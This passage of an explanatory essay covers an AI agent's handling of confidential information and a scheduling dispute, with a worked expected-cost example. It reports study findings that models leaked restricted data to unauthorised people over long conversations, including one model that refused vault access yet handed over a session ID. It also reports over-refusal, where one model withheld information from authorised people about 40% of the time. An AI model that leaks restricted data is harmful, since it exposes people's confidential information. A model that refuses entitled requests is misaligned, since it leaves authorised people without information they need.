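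Models do not always keep such information private for long. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell from 98.6 to 77.8 between its first and last replies in the same conversations. Its last replies revealed restricted information to an unauthorised person in 36% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 did better, but its score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds.

In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused someone access to a protected vault, then gave them a valuable session ID while repeating that direct access was prohibited. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model applied the policy to the vault but not to the information inside it. Dana's agent could make the same mistake by refusing to forward Dana's message and then summarising it.

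Too much secrecy also causes problems. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing in these tests, but it gave authorised people what they asked for only about 60% of the time. When Yang and colleagues removed the other people from the conversation, it did so 99.5% of the time, but leaked information to 32% of the attackers. Its caution seems to have depended on who else was present. An agent that didn't tell the chief operating officer about the two payments would leave the person entitled to decide without the figures they need.

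Yang and colleagues recommend checking permissions outside the model instead of relying on the prompt. The company could let the agent retrieve Dana's confidential notes only while it is working for someone with permission to see them. But when working for anyone else, the agent might have to choose a default without its best evidence.

### When Dana's deputy and the sales lead disagree

Suppose it is 15:30 on Tuesday and Dana is on a plane until 18:00. The deputy writes, "Make it the 12th." The sales lead replies, "No, it has to be the 5th." The agent has until 17:00 to confirm the venue.

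First, the agent should find out whether the deputy has Dana's powers while Dana is away. The job title is weak evidence, because some deputies only help with the work. A company policy would settle the question, and so might an automatic reply from Dana that reads, "My deputy will make any urgent decisions about events." If the deputy has the power, the agent should point out that choosing the 12th will waste €2,600 on flights, and then follow the deputy's decision. The sales lead can object but cannot veto the date.

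If the deputy lacks that power, neither colleague can choose the date. The agent should write to the person both of them answer to:

> I can't reach Dana until 18:00, and I have to confirm a venue for the supplier dinner by 17:00. Dana's deputy wants 12 June and the sales lead wants 5 June. As far as I know, neither of them has authority over the date. The caterer has paid €1,800 for staff on the 12th, and the sales lead has paid €2,600 for flights for the 5th. Which date should I confirm, or who should decide?

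The agent should copy in both colleagues, so that each can correct its account of the dispute. It should also ask the venue for more time. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that Dana meant 12 June, a correct answer is worth €1,320. If there is also an 80% chance that Dana will reply soon after landing, extending the hold until 19:00 is worth about €1,056, so it would be worth paying even a €200 fee.

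If nobody answers and the venue refuses, the agent has to use a default. It should then consider what the two colleagues know, regardless of their authority. "Make it the 12th" only expresses a preference, so the probability stays at 60%, and the expected total cost is €200 lower for 5 June.

But suppose the deputy adds, "Dana told me last week that it would be the 12th." If the deputy would name the right date nine times out of ten, the probability that Dana meant 12 June rises to:

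(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%

The expected cost is then about €2,800 for 12 June and €4,600 for 5 June, counting everyone's losses. If the agent counts only the company's money and expects no claim from the caterer, the two dates cost almost the same. The sales lead's insistence on 5 June changes little, because they have already paid for that date.

The agent should also check where the deputy's information came from. If the deputy only looked at the calendar entry that the agent had already used for its 60% estimate, counting that entry again would make the agent too confident.

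When it confirms the 12th, the agent should tell both colleagues that it chose a default because the hold was about to lapse, and that it has not decided which of them had authority. It should send Dana the same explanation and say how to switch to the 5th.
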